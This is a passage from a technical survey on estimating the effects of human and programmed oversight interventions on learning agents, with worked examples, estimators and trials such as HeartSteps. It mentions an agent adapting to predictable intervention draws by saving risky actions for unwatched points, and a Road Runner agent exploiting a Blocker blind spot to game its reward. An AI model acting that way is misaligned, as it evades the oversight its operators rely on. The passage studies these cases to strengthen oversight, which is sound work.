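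Randomising the interventions does not make the Markov assumption true. Suppose the first intervention also makes the agent more careful. In a risky state with no second intervention, the agent then fails 30% of the time if there was a first intervention and 60% of the time if there wasn't, but the recorded state is "risky" in both cases. State weighting therefore estimates a failure rate of 33.5% for never intervening, instead of 38%, because it uses outcomes from agents that were corrected earlier to estimate outcomes for agents that were never corrected. Adding the earlier intervention to the state fixes this. For a language-model agent, however, the state may have to be the whole transcript, and the state weights then turn back into products over the whole history.

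### Which estimator does best

Researchers mostly test these estimators in simulations, where they can run the target policy and learn its true value. Dudík and colleagues reported that the doubly robust estimator consistently had lower variance than earlier techniques for single decisions. No estimator is clearly best for sequences of decisions. Voloshin, Le, Jiang and Yue (2019), in *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, compared many estimators across a range of environments and found that the best one depended on the length of the episodes, the difference between the two policies and the quality of the model.

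In the Criteo log, Lefortier and colleagues found that normalised weights often balanced bias and variance better than plain weights. But when the weights are very uneven, their average tends to be too low, and dividing by it can make the estimate badly wrong. The researchers therefore limited their benchmark to ads with one product.

For an overseer with one or a few decision points and moderate probabilities, the doubly robust estimator with logged probabilities is a good default because a bad model cannot bias it. With dozens of decisions, every precise estimate of a very different policy depends on a model or the Markov assumption for its precision. Simulated tests cannot show which of these assumptions fits a new agent.

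### A health coach without recorded probabilities

Ozolcer and Bae (2025), in *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, applied these methods to a language-model agent whose log did not include the probabilities. The agent answered questions about users' health data. At each turn it could search the web, run code, send an email or use no tool, and it could reply briefly or in detail. Seven students exchanged 350 turns with it and rated 280 of them.

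Ozolcer and Bae trained classifiers to predict the agent's choices from the conversation and the user's characteristics, and used the predicted probabilities in the weights. The classifiers' calibration error, the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, was 0.050 for the style of reply and 0.157 for the choice of tool. With an error of 0.157, a choice whose true probability is 0.25 could have a predicted probability of 0.09 or 0.41, which would make its weight about 11 or 2.5 instead of 4.

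Good calibration would not have been enough either, because recording 0.24 at every point in the earlier example is perfectly calibrated overall but leaves all the confounding in place. The weights also cannot correct for anything the classifiers did not use.

Always using a tool scored 0.304 on their combined measure of reward (95% interval 0.001 to 0.524), and never using one scored 0.044 (−0.045 to 0.198). The intervals overlap, and the ranking depends on how the measure combines its parts. On the unweighted score for tool results and engagement, always using a tool did worst of the four policies they compared.

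They also found that heavy tool use harmed users with low health literacy and high confidence in their own abilities. It is plausible that an average could hide such harm, but the evidence is weak. With seven people split into four groups, at least one group has no more than one member, so an apparent group effect may be one student's taste. Ozolcer and Bae say that the sample limits their conclusions, and they do not claim to estimate the value of a policy over a whole conversation.

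Other researchers have tried to do without logged probabilities on a larger scale. *Beyond IPS* (2026) describes a method for advertising that runs each candidate policy on recorded situations and trains a classifier to tell which policy produced which ad. It then uses the classifier's outputs as weights, capped at 100. Each simulated trial has 70,000 logged ads, far more than the health coach's 280 ratings, but the method can still balance only what the log contains. This limitation matters in practice, since *Imitation-Regularized Offline Learning* reports that the published features of the Criteo log are not enough to reproduce the policy that generated it. Analysts could still weight the Criteo data correctly because the company had saved the probabilities.

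## Human overseers of reinforcement learning agents, from 2011

Web companies could log the probability of each choice because a program made it, but nobody knows how likely a human overseer was to step in. Robotics researchers started with random handovers of control, whose probability they knew, and then moved to handovers at a person's discretion. This made training easier for the person but removed the known probabilities that the estimators need. An experimenter can restore them and still use the person's judgement by recording what the person wants before making a random draw.

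### A coin toss for training

In imitation learning, an agent learns to copy an expert. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010; presented at a conference in 2011) addresses a weakness of this approach. An agent trained only on the expert's runs has little training data from the situations that its own mistakes lead to, so one mistake tends to cause more. If it errs with probability $\epsilon$ in the situations the expert meets, it can make as many as $T^2\epsilon$ mistakes over $T$ steps.

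DAgger (for "dataset aggregation") trains the agent in rounds. In round $i$, the expert controls each step with probability $\beta_i$ and the agent controls it otherwise. The expert also gives the right action as a label for every situation that arises, and the agent then trains on the labels from every round so far.

The control action at each of these steps is randomised with a known probability. Within one round, an analyst could compare expert-controlled steps with agent-controlled steps to estimate the effect of one step of expert control when control of later steps is randomised in the same way. Pooling the rounds without weights would give a misleading estimate, because $\beta_i$ falls as the agent improves, which makes expert control most common in the rounds with the worst agent.

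Ross and colleagues instead used the draw to collect training data from a useful range of situations, and they judged the method by how well the trained agent did alone. The version that often worked best in practice has no randomness, since the expert has full control in the first round and none afterwards. In Super Mario Bros., halving $\beta_i$ each round did slightly better, with an average distance of 3,030 per stage against 2,980. Ross and colleagues suggested that occasional expert control made the data more varied by getting Mario past obstacles where he would otherwise have stayed stuck.

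### The person chooses the moment

In *HG-DAgger* (2018), Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues called DAgger's rule a "weighted coin toss" and argued that it suits human experts badly. Drivers whose steering only sometimes takes effect feel a lag in the controls and change how they drive, so their recorded actions are not the ones they would normally take. In HG-DAgger, short for "human-gated DAgger", the agent drives until the expert thinks it has entered an unsafe situation. The expert then takes over, steers back to safety and returns control to the agent.

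Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on a real car with simulated obstacles. Over 5,000 samples, the agent trained with HG-DAgger never collided or left the road. The agent trained with DAgger collided once and left the road once, and one trained only on demonstrations collided once and left the road six times. The researchers warn that these data are too limited for firm conclusions.

The human gate causes two problems for estimating the effect of a takeover. Kelly and colleagues model the expert as seeing the full state of the world, while the data contain only what the agent observes, so the data can omit the expert's reasons for taking over. In their model, the expert also takes over in every unsafe state and in no safe one. This violates positivity, so even a complete record would not show what happens in an unsafe state without a takeover.

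Their data do show that people take over in dangerous places. They logged how uncertain the agent was at each takeover and derived an uncertainty threshold from the later entries. In simulation, an agent that started in situations above this threshold had 12 times as many collisions per metre as one that started below it. The agent drove alone in these tests, so they measure how dangerous the situations were but not how much a takeover would help.

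More recent work has used interventions to make reinforcement learning practical on physical robots, where unguided exploration can be unsafe or unproductive. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes several such systems. RLIF treats the start of an intervention as a negative reward, so the robot can learn even from a clumsy correction. HIL-SERL stores human corrections both as demonstrations and as ordinary experience. According to *UniIntervene++*, these systems generally rely on the operator to monitor the robot, decide when to intervene and supply the correction. The method in *UniIntervene++* gives these tasks to a second learning agent and keeps a human as a backup.

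The timing rules it describes in earlier systems depend on the operator's judgement or on estimates of novelty and risk, and none uses a random draw with a logged probability. So the robots' success shows that training with interventions works, but not what any particular kind of intervention contributes. That would be easier to study if a program decided when to intervene, because it could add a random draw to its decisions and log the probability.

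### Four and a half hours of blocking

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, asked whether an agent could learn a task without a single catastrophe. They used three Atari games and defined the catastrophes themselves: moving the paddle near the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting the player's own barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level of Road Runner. A different action at the last moment could avoid each catastrophe, so the overseer didn't need to be good at the games.

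Two of the researchers acted as overseers. For 4.5 hours, the overseer watched every frame of a slowed-down game, replaced any catastrophic action with a safe one, and gave the agent a penalty. A neural network called the Blocker then learned to imitate the overseer's decisions and took over for another 12 to 24 hours at full speed. The researchers set the Blocker's threshold to let through as few catastrophes as possible, even though this meant blocking some safe actions.

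They compared this scheme with two others. Agents without any oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. Agents that were penalised but not blocked caused far fewer, but never stopped causing them. Agents that were blocked caused none in Pong and Space Invaders, and their death rate in Road Runner was 0.0001 per frame, compared with 0.005 without oversight.

These comparisons are between whole training runs. The researchers decided which agents to block, so an overseer's sense of danger does not confound them. Comparison with the runs without oversight shows that the penalty and the blocking together prevent catastrophes, and comparison with the penalty-only runs shows that the blocking itself matters. Neither comparison gives the effect of blocking a single action. That effect can't be estimated from the log of a blocked run either, because the overseer blocked every action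 that looked catastrophic.

Saunders and colleagues also counted the catastrophic actions the agent attempted, and took this as the number of catastrophes it would have caused without blocking. In Pong, the agent made about one attempt per 100,000 frames. The estimate is reasonable for Pong because a paddle about to enter the forbidden zone will enter it unless blocked. In general, the estimate requires the Blocker to be right about every attempt and the agent to behave the same without blocking. The second condition is doubtful if the agent adapts to being overridden.

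An overseer's effect can also change over time. With an early version of the Blocker, deaths in Road Runner were rare for the first 16 million frames, then became almost as frequent as without oversight. The agent could score more by dying at the right moment and replaying the first level, and it had found a corner of the screen where the Blocker did not detect the danger. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the training data, and the retrained Blocker reduced the death rate by a factor of 20. An estimate based on the early frames would have greatly overstated the original Blocker's effect in the later ones.

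Collecting examples took little human time because the untrained agent kept trying catastrophic actions. In Pong, the overseer needed 0.8 seconds per frame and saw one attempt every 166 frames, so collecting 120 examples took a little over four hours. It would have taken 110 days with an agent that made one attempt every 100,000 frames. In a short version of the paper, Saunders and colleagues (2018) estimated that a person would have needed 125 hours to supervise all 5 million frames of a Space Invaders run, but at the speed they report (40,000 frames in four hours), it would take 500 hours. Examples are also slow to collect in experiments on interventions, because the overseer of a competent agent seldom has a reason to intervene.

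### Request first, draw second

An experimenter can combine a person's judgement with a random draw. At each decision point, the overseer either requests an intervention or doesn't, and the program adds that choice to the recorded history. The program then intervenes at random, with a high probability if there was a request and a low probability otherwise. It therefore withholds a few requested interventions and makes a few that nobody requested. The probability of intervening depends only on the recorded history, which includes the overseer's choice.

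Bareinboim and colleagues call this kind of procedure counterfactual randomisation, because it can show what happens when the action taken differs from the intended one. *Sequential Counterfactual Decision-Making Under Confounded Reward* (2022) gives the example of a computer in a steering wheel that senses which way the driver wants to turn and then determines which way the car turns. The example assumes that the computer senses the driver's choice correctly and that road conditions don't change between the driver's choice and the computer's. For an overseer, this means that the draw must follow the request immediately, and that silence counts as "no request" only if the overseer was watching.

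In the running example of 1,000 decision points, the overseer wants to intervene at 180 of the 200 risky points and 40 of the 800 safe ones. Suppose the program intervenes with probability 0.9 where there is a request and 0.1 where there isn't. The expected data are:

| Overseer's choice | Points with intervention | Failures there | Points without | Failures there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request (220) | 198 | 52.2 (26.4%) | 22 | 11 (50%) |
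| No request (780) | 78 | 8.2 (10.5%) | 702 | 45 (6.4%) |

Intervening lowers the failure rate by 23.6 percentage points where the overseer requests it and raises it by 4.1 points elsewhere. Weighting these effects by 220 and 780 gives the average effect of −2 points. As with the fair coin, the analyst doesn't need to know where the risks were or what the overseer noticed.

With 1,000 points, the standard errors are about 11 points for the requested interventions and 3.6 for the others, so a real experiment would have to be larger. With 10,000 points, they fall to about 3.5 and 1.1. How many requests to withhold depends on how much harm withholding each intervention may do.

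### What the two effects say about the overseer

The effect of −23.6 points means that the overseer's requests are worth carrying out. The overseer also recognises danger well, since without an intervention the agent fails at 50% of the points where the overseer requests one and 6.4% of the others. But an overseer could recognise danger and still be useless, for example if a robot stopped halfway through a bad turn falls over anyway. The failure rates without intervention would then be the same, but the effect of the requested interventions would be near zero.

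The effect of +4.1 points means that the overseer is right, on average, not to request more interventions. A negative effect would mean that the overseer was missing chances to help. But both effects are averages over good and bad decisions. The 780 points without a request include 20 risky ones where intervening would have lowered the failure rate by 30 points, and the 220 requests include 40 at safe points where intervening did harm. If the log contains even a rough measure of risk, the analyst can look for such mistakes by splitting both groups by risk.

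The four failure rates also give the value of any policy based on the requests. For example, doing the opposite of what the overseer asks would lead to failure in 19.2% of cases, compared with 10.8% for carrying out every request.

The experiment cannot show how many individual interventions prevented a failure. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) calls a counterfactual distribution realisable if some physical procedure can produce samples from it. The distribution needed here is not realisable, because each point reveals only one of its two outcomes. If all 220 requested interventions took place, there would be 52 fewer failures than if none did. That could mean 52 interventions prevented a failure and none caused one, or that as many as 110 prevented a failure and 58 caused one.

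### Using a person's intended action

A program can also treat the overseer's request as evidence, without always obeying it. In *Human-Assisted Agent for Sequential Decision-Making*, Zhang and Bareinboim contrasted an agent that replaces a human decision-maker with one that takes the human's decision as a suggestion. Later, in *Can Humans Be out of the Loop?* (2022), they proved that the best policy that uses the person's intended action is never worse than the best policy that does not, because a policy can always ignore extra information. They also proved that the intended action adds nothing if the person bases it only on things the program also observes.

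More surprisingly, the person's choice can be valuable even if it is usually wrong. In their example, a physician decides whether to give a patient a drug. The result depends partly on the patient's mood and wealth, which the physician sees and the program does not. For patients with low levels of the hormone corticosteroid, their figures work out as follows:

| Rule | Good results |
|---|---|
| Always give the drug | 55% |
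| Never give the drug | 55% |
| Do what the physician intends | 25% |
| Do the opposite | 85% |

An ordinary randomised trial would find that the drug makes no difference to these patients. But the physician's intention is evidence about mood and wealth, because the physician reacts to them consistently, though badly. In simulations with repeated visits, a program that learned to use the intention earned an average reward of 79.2, compared with 50.2 for a program that ignored it and 19.2 for the physician alone. When Zhang and Bareinboim let the program consult the physician only half the time, it still got nearly half the benefit.

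In the running example, a program that cannot observe risk can achieve a failure rate of 14% at best without the overseer's requests, and 10.8% by following them. A program that observes risk exactly can achieve 10% by intervening only at risky points. The requests don't help this second program, because at a given level of risk, intervening has the same effect whether or not the overseer made a request.

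The proof compares the best possible policies, but with limited data, a program that uses more information has more to estimate and may do worse for a while. The result also assumes that people keep reporting their true intentions.

### Interventions that never arrive

Sometimes the program assigns an intervention that doesn't reach the agent in time. Suppose this happens at a quarter of the risky points where the overseer made a request, because events move faster there, but never at the safe points. An analyst could compare the requested points in four ways:

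| Comparison | Apparent effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Assigned against withheld | −17.5 |
| The same, divided by the share of assigned interventions that arrived | −22.0 |
| Arrived against withheld, leaving out the late ones | −24.6 |
| Arrived against all others | −31.1 |

The effect of assignment, −17.5 points, is what the operator gains from the system as it works now, including its delays. The last two comparisons are biased because the late interventions were all at risky points. The group where the intervention arrived therefore contains a larger share of safe points than its comparison group, which makes the intervention look more effective than it is.

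Dividing the effect of assignment by the effect of assignment on delivery gives the instrumental-variable estimate:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[Y\mid A=1]-\mathbb{E}[Y\mid A=0]}{\mathbb{E}[C\mid A=1]-\mathbb{E}[C\mid A=0]},$$

where $C$ is 1 if an intervention reached the agent in time and all the averages are over requested points. Here 79.5% of the assigned interventions arrived and none of the withheld ones did, so the estimate is $-17.5/0.795 = -22.0$. This is the true average effect at points where an assigned intervention would arrive in time. It is a little smaller than −23.6 because more of these points are safe.

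The instrumental-variable estimate assumes that assignment affects the outcome only through delivery. A late message that still distracts the agent breaks this assumption and biases the estimate. Because the estimate divides by the share of interventions delivered, it is also unreliable when few arrive. If only one in ten did, the division would multiply both the standard error and any bias by ten.

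An intervention can also happen when none was assigned, for example if the program withholds an overseer's request and the overseer uses the emergency stop instead. The formula can account for this if the log records the stop and the stop counts as the same intervention. The estimate then applies only to points where the draw determined whether an intervention happened, and it requires that assigning an intervention never prevents one that would otherwise have happened.

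### Overseers and agents who notice the draws

Overseers will probably notice when a program withholds the interventions they request. Kelly and colleagues cite evidence that pilots often overcorrect when they know a system has reduced their control. *Optimal sequential decision-making with initiation regimes* (Laurendeau, Sarvet and Stensrud, 2026) describes a similar problem in medicine. People who cannot enforce their choices have little reason to state them or even think about them, and their answers may become less reliable after the program has contradicted them several times. According to the paper, nobody has yet run a trial that records people's preferences before each of a series of random assignments.

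In the running example, an overseer might make up for the withheld requests by asking more often, at all 200 risky points and 160 of the safe ones. The effect at requested points would then be −14.4 points instead of −23.6, even though the intervention is the same. This estimate is correct for the requests the overseer now makes, but not for those the overseer would make if the program always complied. To check for this, an experimenter can have the program carry out every request in some randomly chosen sessions, tell the overseer which sessions these are, and compare how often the overseer asks in them and in the other sessions.

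Laurendeau and colleagues propose a way to rely less on such reports. Under an "initiation regime", a person makes all the decisions until a program takes over and makes the rest. The program can use the person's earlier choices but receives no new ones. The best initiation regime is at least as good as both the person alone and the best program that uses only the recorded history, because each of these is a special case of an initiation regime. For an overseer, this would mean carrying out every request up to some decision point and following a fixed intervention policy from then on.

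The agent must not be able to predict the draws either. If it knew when the program would not intervene, it might save its risky actions for those points, making them more dangerous than the points with intervention. The program should therefore commit the agent to its proposed action before drawing, use random numbers that the agent cannot predict, and pause for the same time whatever the draw's result. These precautions don't prevent a learning agent from gradually adapting to the interventions themselves.

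### When nobody randomised

For an old log without random draws, a sensitivity analysis can show how strong the confounding would have to be to change the conclusion. In the ordinary log of the running example, the agent failed at 58 of the 220 points with intervention and 50 of the 780 without. The log doesn't show how often the agent would have failed at the 220 points if the overseer had not intervened, so the true effect at those points could be anywhere from −73.6 to +26.4 percentage points.

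To narrow this range, the analyst has to assume something about how well the overseer picks out danger. One way is to state how much greater the odds of failure without intervention were at the points the overseer chose than at the others:

| Assumed odds ratio | Implied failure rate without intervention | Effect at the 220 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no confounding) | 6.4% | +20.0 |
| 2 | 12.0% | +14.3 |
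| 5.2 | 26.4% | 0 |
| 10 | 40.7% | −14.3 |
| 14.6 (the truth here) | 50.0% | −23.6 |

The overseer's interventions helped on average if the odds ratio was above 5.2. Someone who knows the overseer may be confident that it was, and if they can place it between 10 and 20, the effect is between about −14 and −31 points. But the log is equally consistent with every row of the table. Withholding even a small random share of the requests would let the analyst estimate the odds ratio instead of assuming it.

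## Micro-randomised trials, from 2015

Designers of health apps, like overseers, must decide many times a day whether to intervene, because a prompt can help a person or merely annoy them. Since 2015, researchers have run trials in which a program makes each of these decisions by a random draw, and they have developed estimators suited to hundreds of draws per person. In these trials the program intervenes on a person, and in some trials the program is itself a reinforcement learning system, whereas an overseer intervenes on the learning system. The estimators work the same way in both cases, but some of their assumptions are easier to defend for people than for agents.

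### Hundreds of draws per person

Klasnja, Hekler and colleagues proposed the design in *Micro-Randomized Trials* (2015) because an ordinary trial, which assigns each person to an app or to no app, can't show when a prompt helps. In a micro-randomised trial, the app randomly decides at every decision point whether to send a prompt. Soon after each decision, the researchers measure a proximal outcome, which the prompt is meant to change. The distal outcome is the long-term goal.

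Their example was HeartSteps, an app and wristband that encourage inactive adults to walk. The trial had five decision points a day for 42 days, or 210 per person. The researchers planned to send a suggestion with probability 0.4 and count the steps in the next 60 minutes, but eventually used a probability of 0.6 and a window of 30 minutes. Qian, Walton and colleagues (2021), in *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions*, explain that people in the pilot left their phones in bags and pockets and missed about one suggestion a day. The researchers therefore raised the average to three a day so that people would see two. They chose 30 minutes because a shorter window might leave no time for a walk, while an hour of ordinary movement could hide the effect of a one-minute stretch.

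The program made no draw if the phone's sensors suggested that the person was driving or already walking, or if the person had switched off suggestions for a few hours. The person then counted as "unavailable", and the program sent nothing. People were available at about 80% of decision points. The trial provides no information about suggestions sent when people were unavailable, so an app based on its results has to keep the same restrictions.

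Earlier interventions can also change who is available. Klasnja and colleagues point out that people who respond well may already be walking at later decision points, and people who find the suggestions annoying may keep switching them off. The effect in week five is therefore averaged over a different group of people than the effect in week one, even if nobody leaves the trial.

Randomising at every decision point helps show when to intervene. To compare two complete intervention policies, it is simpler to randomly assign each person to one of them at the start. BariFit, a trial for people who had had weight-loss surgery, used both methods. It randomly assigned each person once to one of two rules for setting daily step goals, and it randomised five times a day whether to send them an activity suggestion.

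### The excursion effect

Suppose the program follows the trial's random draws up to decision point $t$, and then either intervenes or does not. The causal excursion effect is the average difference this makes to the next outcome:

$$\beta(t,s) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\,Y_{t+1}(1) \,\bigm|\, I_t = 1,\; S_t = s\,\bigr] - \mathbb{E}\bigl[\,Y_{t+1}(0) \,\bigm|\, I_t = 1,\; S_t = s\,\bigr].$$

Here $Y_{t+1}(a)$ is the outcome that follows decision $t$ if the program makes its earlier draws as usual and then assigns $a$. The indicator $I_t$ is 1 if the person is available. $S_t$ contains the variables the analyst wants to split the effect by, such as the person's location, and can be empty.

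Boruvka, Almirall and colleagues (2016), in *Assessing Time-Varying Causal Effect Moderation in Mobile Health*, derived the excursion effect by generalising the blip effect. A blip effect applies to one complete history, and after a hundred decision points no two people have the same history. The excursion effect averages over the parts of the history not in $S_t$.

They showed that, with assignment probability $e(H_t)$, the effect equals

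$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{A_t\,Y_{t+1}}{e(H_t)} - \frac{(1-A_t)\,Y_{t+1}}{1-e(H_t)} \,\middle|\, I_t = 1,\; S_t = s\right].$$

This formula contains only the probability of the current assignment. In an excursion, every other decision is still randomised with the trial's own probabilities, so the other ratios in the trajectory's weight all equal 1, as in the earlier ten-decision example. In HeartSteps, the weights are 1.7 for a suggestion and 2.5 for none. To estimate what would happen if the app sent a suggestion at every available point, about 168 per person, the analyst would need a weight of more than $10^{37}$.

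Boruvka and colleagues also define effects on outcomes several decisions later. The trial's random draws determine the assignments in between, so the formula still needs only one weight.

The drawback is that the effect depends on how often the trial intervened. Suppose a prompt adds 40 steps if there was no prompt at the previous decision point and 10 steps if there was one, and people are always available:

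| Probability of a prompt | Excursion effect (steps) | Average gain per decision point over never prompting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 37 | 3.7 |
| 0.6 | 22 | 13.2 |
| 0.9 | 13 | 11.7 |

*Micro-randomized Trials with Categorical Treatments and Binary Proximal Outcome* (2026) presents this dependence as useful because the sign of the effect indicates whether treating more or less often would improve the proximal outcome. This is true of the outcome right after the prompt, but the sign can mislead an analyst who cares about the total. At a prompt probability of 0.9, the effect is still +13 steps, yet people would walk more in total if the program prompted them less often, because each prompt weakens the next. The analyst also has to estimate the effect on later outcomes to see this.

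### Weighted and centred least squares

The weighted average above is unbiased but noisy, and it doesn't show how the effect changes with time or place. Boruvka and colleagues therefore put the weights into a regression. Their estimator chooses $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to minimise

$$\sum_i \sum_t I_{it}\,W_{it}\,\Bigl[\,Y_{i,t+1} - x_{it}^\top\alpha - \{A_{it} - \tilde e(S_{it})\}\,f(S_{it})^\top\beta\,\Bigr]^2,$$

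where the sum runs over people $i$ and decision points $t$. The term $x^\top\alpha$ is a working model that predicts the outcome from the history, and $f(S)^\top\beta$ is the model of the effect. For a single average effect, $f$ is just 1. The weight is

$$W = \frac{\tilde e(S)}{e(H)} \;\text{ if } A = 1, \qquad W = \frac{1-\tilde e(S)}{1-e(H)} \;\text{ if } A = 0.$$

The analyst can choose any probability between 0 and 1 for $\tilde e$, as long as it depends on the history only through $S$. Subtracting $\tilde e$ from the assignment is called centring.

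Three averages at a given history show why the method works. Writing $m_1$ and $m_0$ for the true mean outcomes with and without the intervention,

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}[W(A-\tilde e)\mid H] &= \tilde e(1-\tilde e) - (1-\tilde e)\tilde e = 0,\\
\mathbb{E}[W(A-\tilde e)^2\mid H] &= \tilde e(1-\tilde e),\\
\mathbb{E}[W(A-\tilde e)\,Y\mid H] &= \tilde e(1-\tilde e)\,\{m_1(H)-m_0(H)\}.
\end{aligned}$$

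At the minimum, the derivative with respect to $\beta$ is zero. The first average removes the working model from this condition, however badly it predicts. The other two leave

$$\sum_t \mathbb{E}\bigl[I_t\,\tilde e(1-\tilde e)\,f(S_t)\,\{m_1(H_t)-m_0(H_t)-f(S_t)^\top\beta\}\bigr] = 0,$$

so $f(S)^\top\beta$ is fitted to the true effects. If $\tilde e$ is constant, every available point counts equally. If the effect does not have the assumed linear form, the result is the closest approximation of that form, as *A Meta-Learning Method for Estimation of Causal Excursion Effects* (2023) explains.

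The earlier single-decision design, with 200 risky and 800 safe points and intervention probabilities of 0.8 and 0.1, shows what centring and weighting each contribute. The true average effect is −2 percentage points. With $\tilde e = 0.24$, the weighted data contain 48 interventions at 200 risky points and 192 at 800 safe ones, which is 24% of each, as if the program had used a constant probability. The regressions give these effects:

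| Regression | Working model without risk | Working model with risk |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +15.4 | −5.8 |
| Centred at the actual probability, no weights | −5.8 | −5.8 |
| Weighted and centred | −2.0 | −2.0 |

Centring removes the confounding even if the working model ignores risk, because $A - e(H)$ averages zero at both risky and safe points. Without the weights, though, least squares would, like g-estimation with a constant effect, give too much influence to the risky points, where the probability was closer to one half.

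Choosing $\tilde e$ so that the weights are close to 1 reduces noise, but it can bias the estimate if $\tilde e$ depends on a variable outside $S$. If $\tilde e$ used risk here while the analyst estimated one overall effect, the weights could all equal 1, but the estimate would return to −5.8. In a simulation by Boruvka and colleagues with a true effect of −0.20, a numerator that depended on a variable outside $S$ gave an average estimate of −0.14.

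In a trial with a constant probability, the analyst can set $\tilde e$ to that probability, which makes all the weights 1. Qian and colleagues say that centring makes no difference to the estimated effect in this case. A good working model still reduces noise. Their working model for HeartSteps used the number of steps in the half hour before each decision.

### Why standard longitudinal regression can be biased

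In their 2015 proposal, Klasnja and colleagues suggested analysing these trials with two standard tools. Multilevel models give each person a separate baseline, and generalised estimating equations (GEE) let the analyst assume a pattern of correlation among a person's outcomes. Klasnja and colleagues also advised against adjusting for anything the intervention could have affected. Boruvka and colleagues later showed that these tools can give biased estimates even though every assignment is random.

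One cause is the unequal weighting in the table above. It arises if the same variable influences both the assignment probability and the size of the effect. Boruvka and colleagues simulated 1,000 trials, each with 30 people and 30 decision points, in which the true effect was −0.20. The table shows the average estimates, with the share of 95% confidence intervals that contained the true effect in brackets:

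| How strongly the effect varies | Weighted and centred | GEE, outcomes treated as independent | GEE, neighbouring outcomes correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.20 (96%) | −0.17 (94%) | −0.16 (86%) |
| 0.5 | −0.20 (95%) | −0.14 (88%) | −0.13 (70%) |
| 0.8 | −0.20 (95%) | −0.10 (78%) | −0.10 (57%) |

Assuming that outcomes are correlated can also cause bias when the assignment probability is constant. Suppose a prompt changes the next outcome by $\beta$ and the one after it by $\theta$, and the regression includes only the current prompt. If the analyst assumes a correlation of $\rho$ between neighbouring outcomes, which fades at greater distances, the software in effect regresses $Y_{t+1} - \rho Y_t$ on $A_t - \rho A_{t-1}$. The previous prompt is now part of the explanatory variable, so its delayed effect enters the estimate, which approaches

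$$\beta - \frac{\rho\,\theta}{1+\rho^2}.$$

For example, a prompt might add 40 steps now and take away 10 after the next decision point, because the person has already walked. With $\rho = 0.5$, the estimate would be 44 instead of 40, even in a larger trial.

The weighted and centred estimator avoids the problem by treating outcomes as independent when fitting the regression. It then accounts for their correlation by calculating the standard errors from the variation between people. Boruvka and colleagues recommend a further correction for trials with 50 people or fewer.

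### What HeartSteps found

Klasnja, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *Efficacy of Contextually Tailored Suggestions for Physical Activity*, reported a six-week trial with 44 adults. The later analysis by Qian and colleagues includes 37. At each available decision point, the program sent a suggestion to take a short walk with probability 0.3, a suggestion to stand up or stretch with probability 0.3, and nothing with probability 0.4. The effects on steps in the next 30 minutes were:

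| Suggestion | Increase | Extra steps | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either kind, whole trial | 14% | 35 | 0.06 |
| Either kind, start of trial | 66% | 167 | below 0.01 |
| Walking, whole trial | 24% | 59 | 0.02 |
| Walking, start of trial | 107% | 271 | below 0.01 |

The suggestions to stand or stretch had no detectable effect, though a step counter is a poor measure of stretching.

Qian and colleagues estimated an average effect of 0.131 on the logarithm of the step count (95% interval −0.006 to 0.268), which corresponds to the 14%. They then let the effect change linearly over time. It started at 0.507 and fell by 0.018 a day (0.006 to 0.031), so the increase in steps dropped from 66% to 16% by the middle of the trial. The fitted line reaches zero at around day 29 and is negative by the end, but this may only mean that the effect did not fall in a straight line.

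The evidence that the effect declined is stronger than the evidence for the overall average effect, but it does not show why the effect declined. People may have got used to the suggestions, or the mix of people available may have changed. The trial sent suggestions at the same rate throughout, so it also can't show whether sending fewer would have preserved the effect.

Walking suggestions appeared to increase the step count more at home or at work (by about 53%) than elsewhere (by 5%). This difference had a p-value of 0.049 and came from one of several secondary analyses, so it is a reason to test location in another trial but is too weak to base a rule on.

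All these numbers measure the effect of sending a suggestion, whether or not the person saw it. If people saw only two thirds of the suggestions, as the researchers expected, and the unseen ones had no effect, the effect of a seen suggestion would be 1.5 times as large on the logarithmic scale.

### How many people a trial needs

Klasnja and colleagues calculated that HeartSteps needed 43 people if they were available half the time, or 33 if they were available 70% of the time. Either sample size would give an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of 0.10 standard deviations at the 5% significance level. They assumed that the effect would be zero on the first day and largest halfway through the trial.

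A simplified calculation for a constant effect shows what determines these numbers. With $n$ people, $T$ decision points, availability $\tau$ and assignment probability $p$, the standard error of the effect is about $1/\sqrt{nT\tau p(1-p)}$ standard deviations. For 80% power, the effect $d$ has to be about 2.8 standard errors, so

$$n \approx \frac{7.85}{T\,\tau\,p(1-p)\,d^2}.$$

With $T = 210$, $p = 0.4$ and $d = 0.1$, this gives 32 people at 50% availability and 23 at 70%. The published numbers are higher, probably because a test that allows the effect to change over time has to estimate more than one coefficient.

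The formula counts an extra decision point as equal to an extra person, which is correct only if the effect is similar for everyone. If a prompt helps some people and annoys others, running the trial for more days improves the estimate for its participants, but improving the estimate for everyone else requires more participants. An assignment probability of 0.4 requires only 4% more data than 0.5, but 0.1 requires 2.8 times as much.

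### Early prompts and distant outcomes

HeartSteps was meant to build a habit, and extra steps in the next half hour do not guarantee one. *Distal Causal Excursion Effects* (Qian, 2025) extends the method to an outcome measured once, at the end of the trial. The distal effect compares this outcome between two versions of the trial. At decision point $t$, the person receives the intervention if available in one version and does not receive it in the other. Both versions randomise as usual at every other decision point, so one weight is again enough.

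Unlike the effect on the next outcome, the distal effect also averages over points when a person is unavailable, where the difference is zero by definition. It also includes any influence of a prompt on later availability. If a prompt helps but leads people to switch off later prompts that would have helped, the distal effect is smaller.

Qian applied this to the suggestions that 37 HeartSteps participants received in the first five weeks. The outcome was the average daily step count in week six. The estimated effect of one decision to send a suggestion was 69 more steps a day (95% interval −107 to 245). In a model where the effect changed linearly over time, the estimate was 344 steps for the first decision point (−74 to 761) and fell by 3.4 with each further point (−0.7 to 7.5). With a more flexible curve, the estimated effect rose during the first week, then declined to zero around the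 end of the second.

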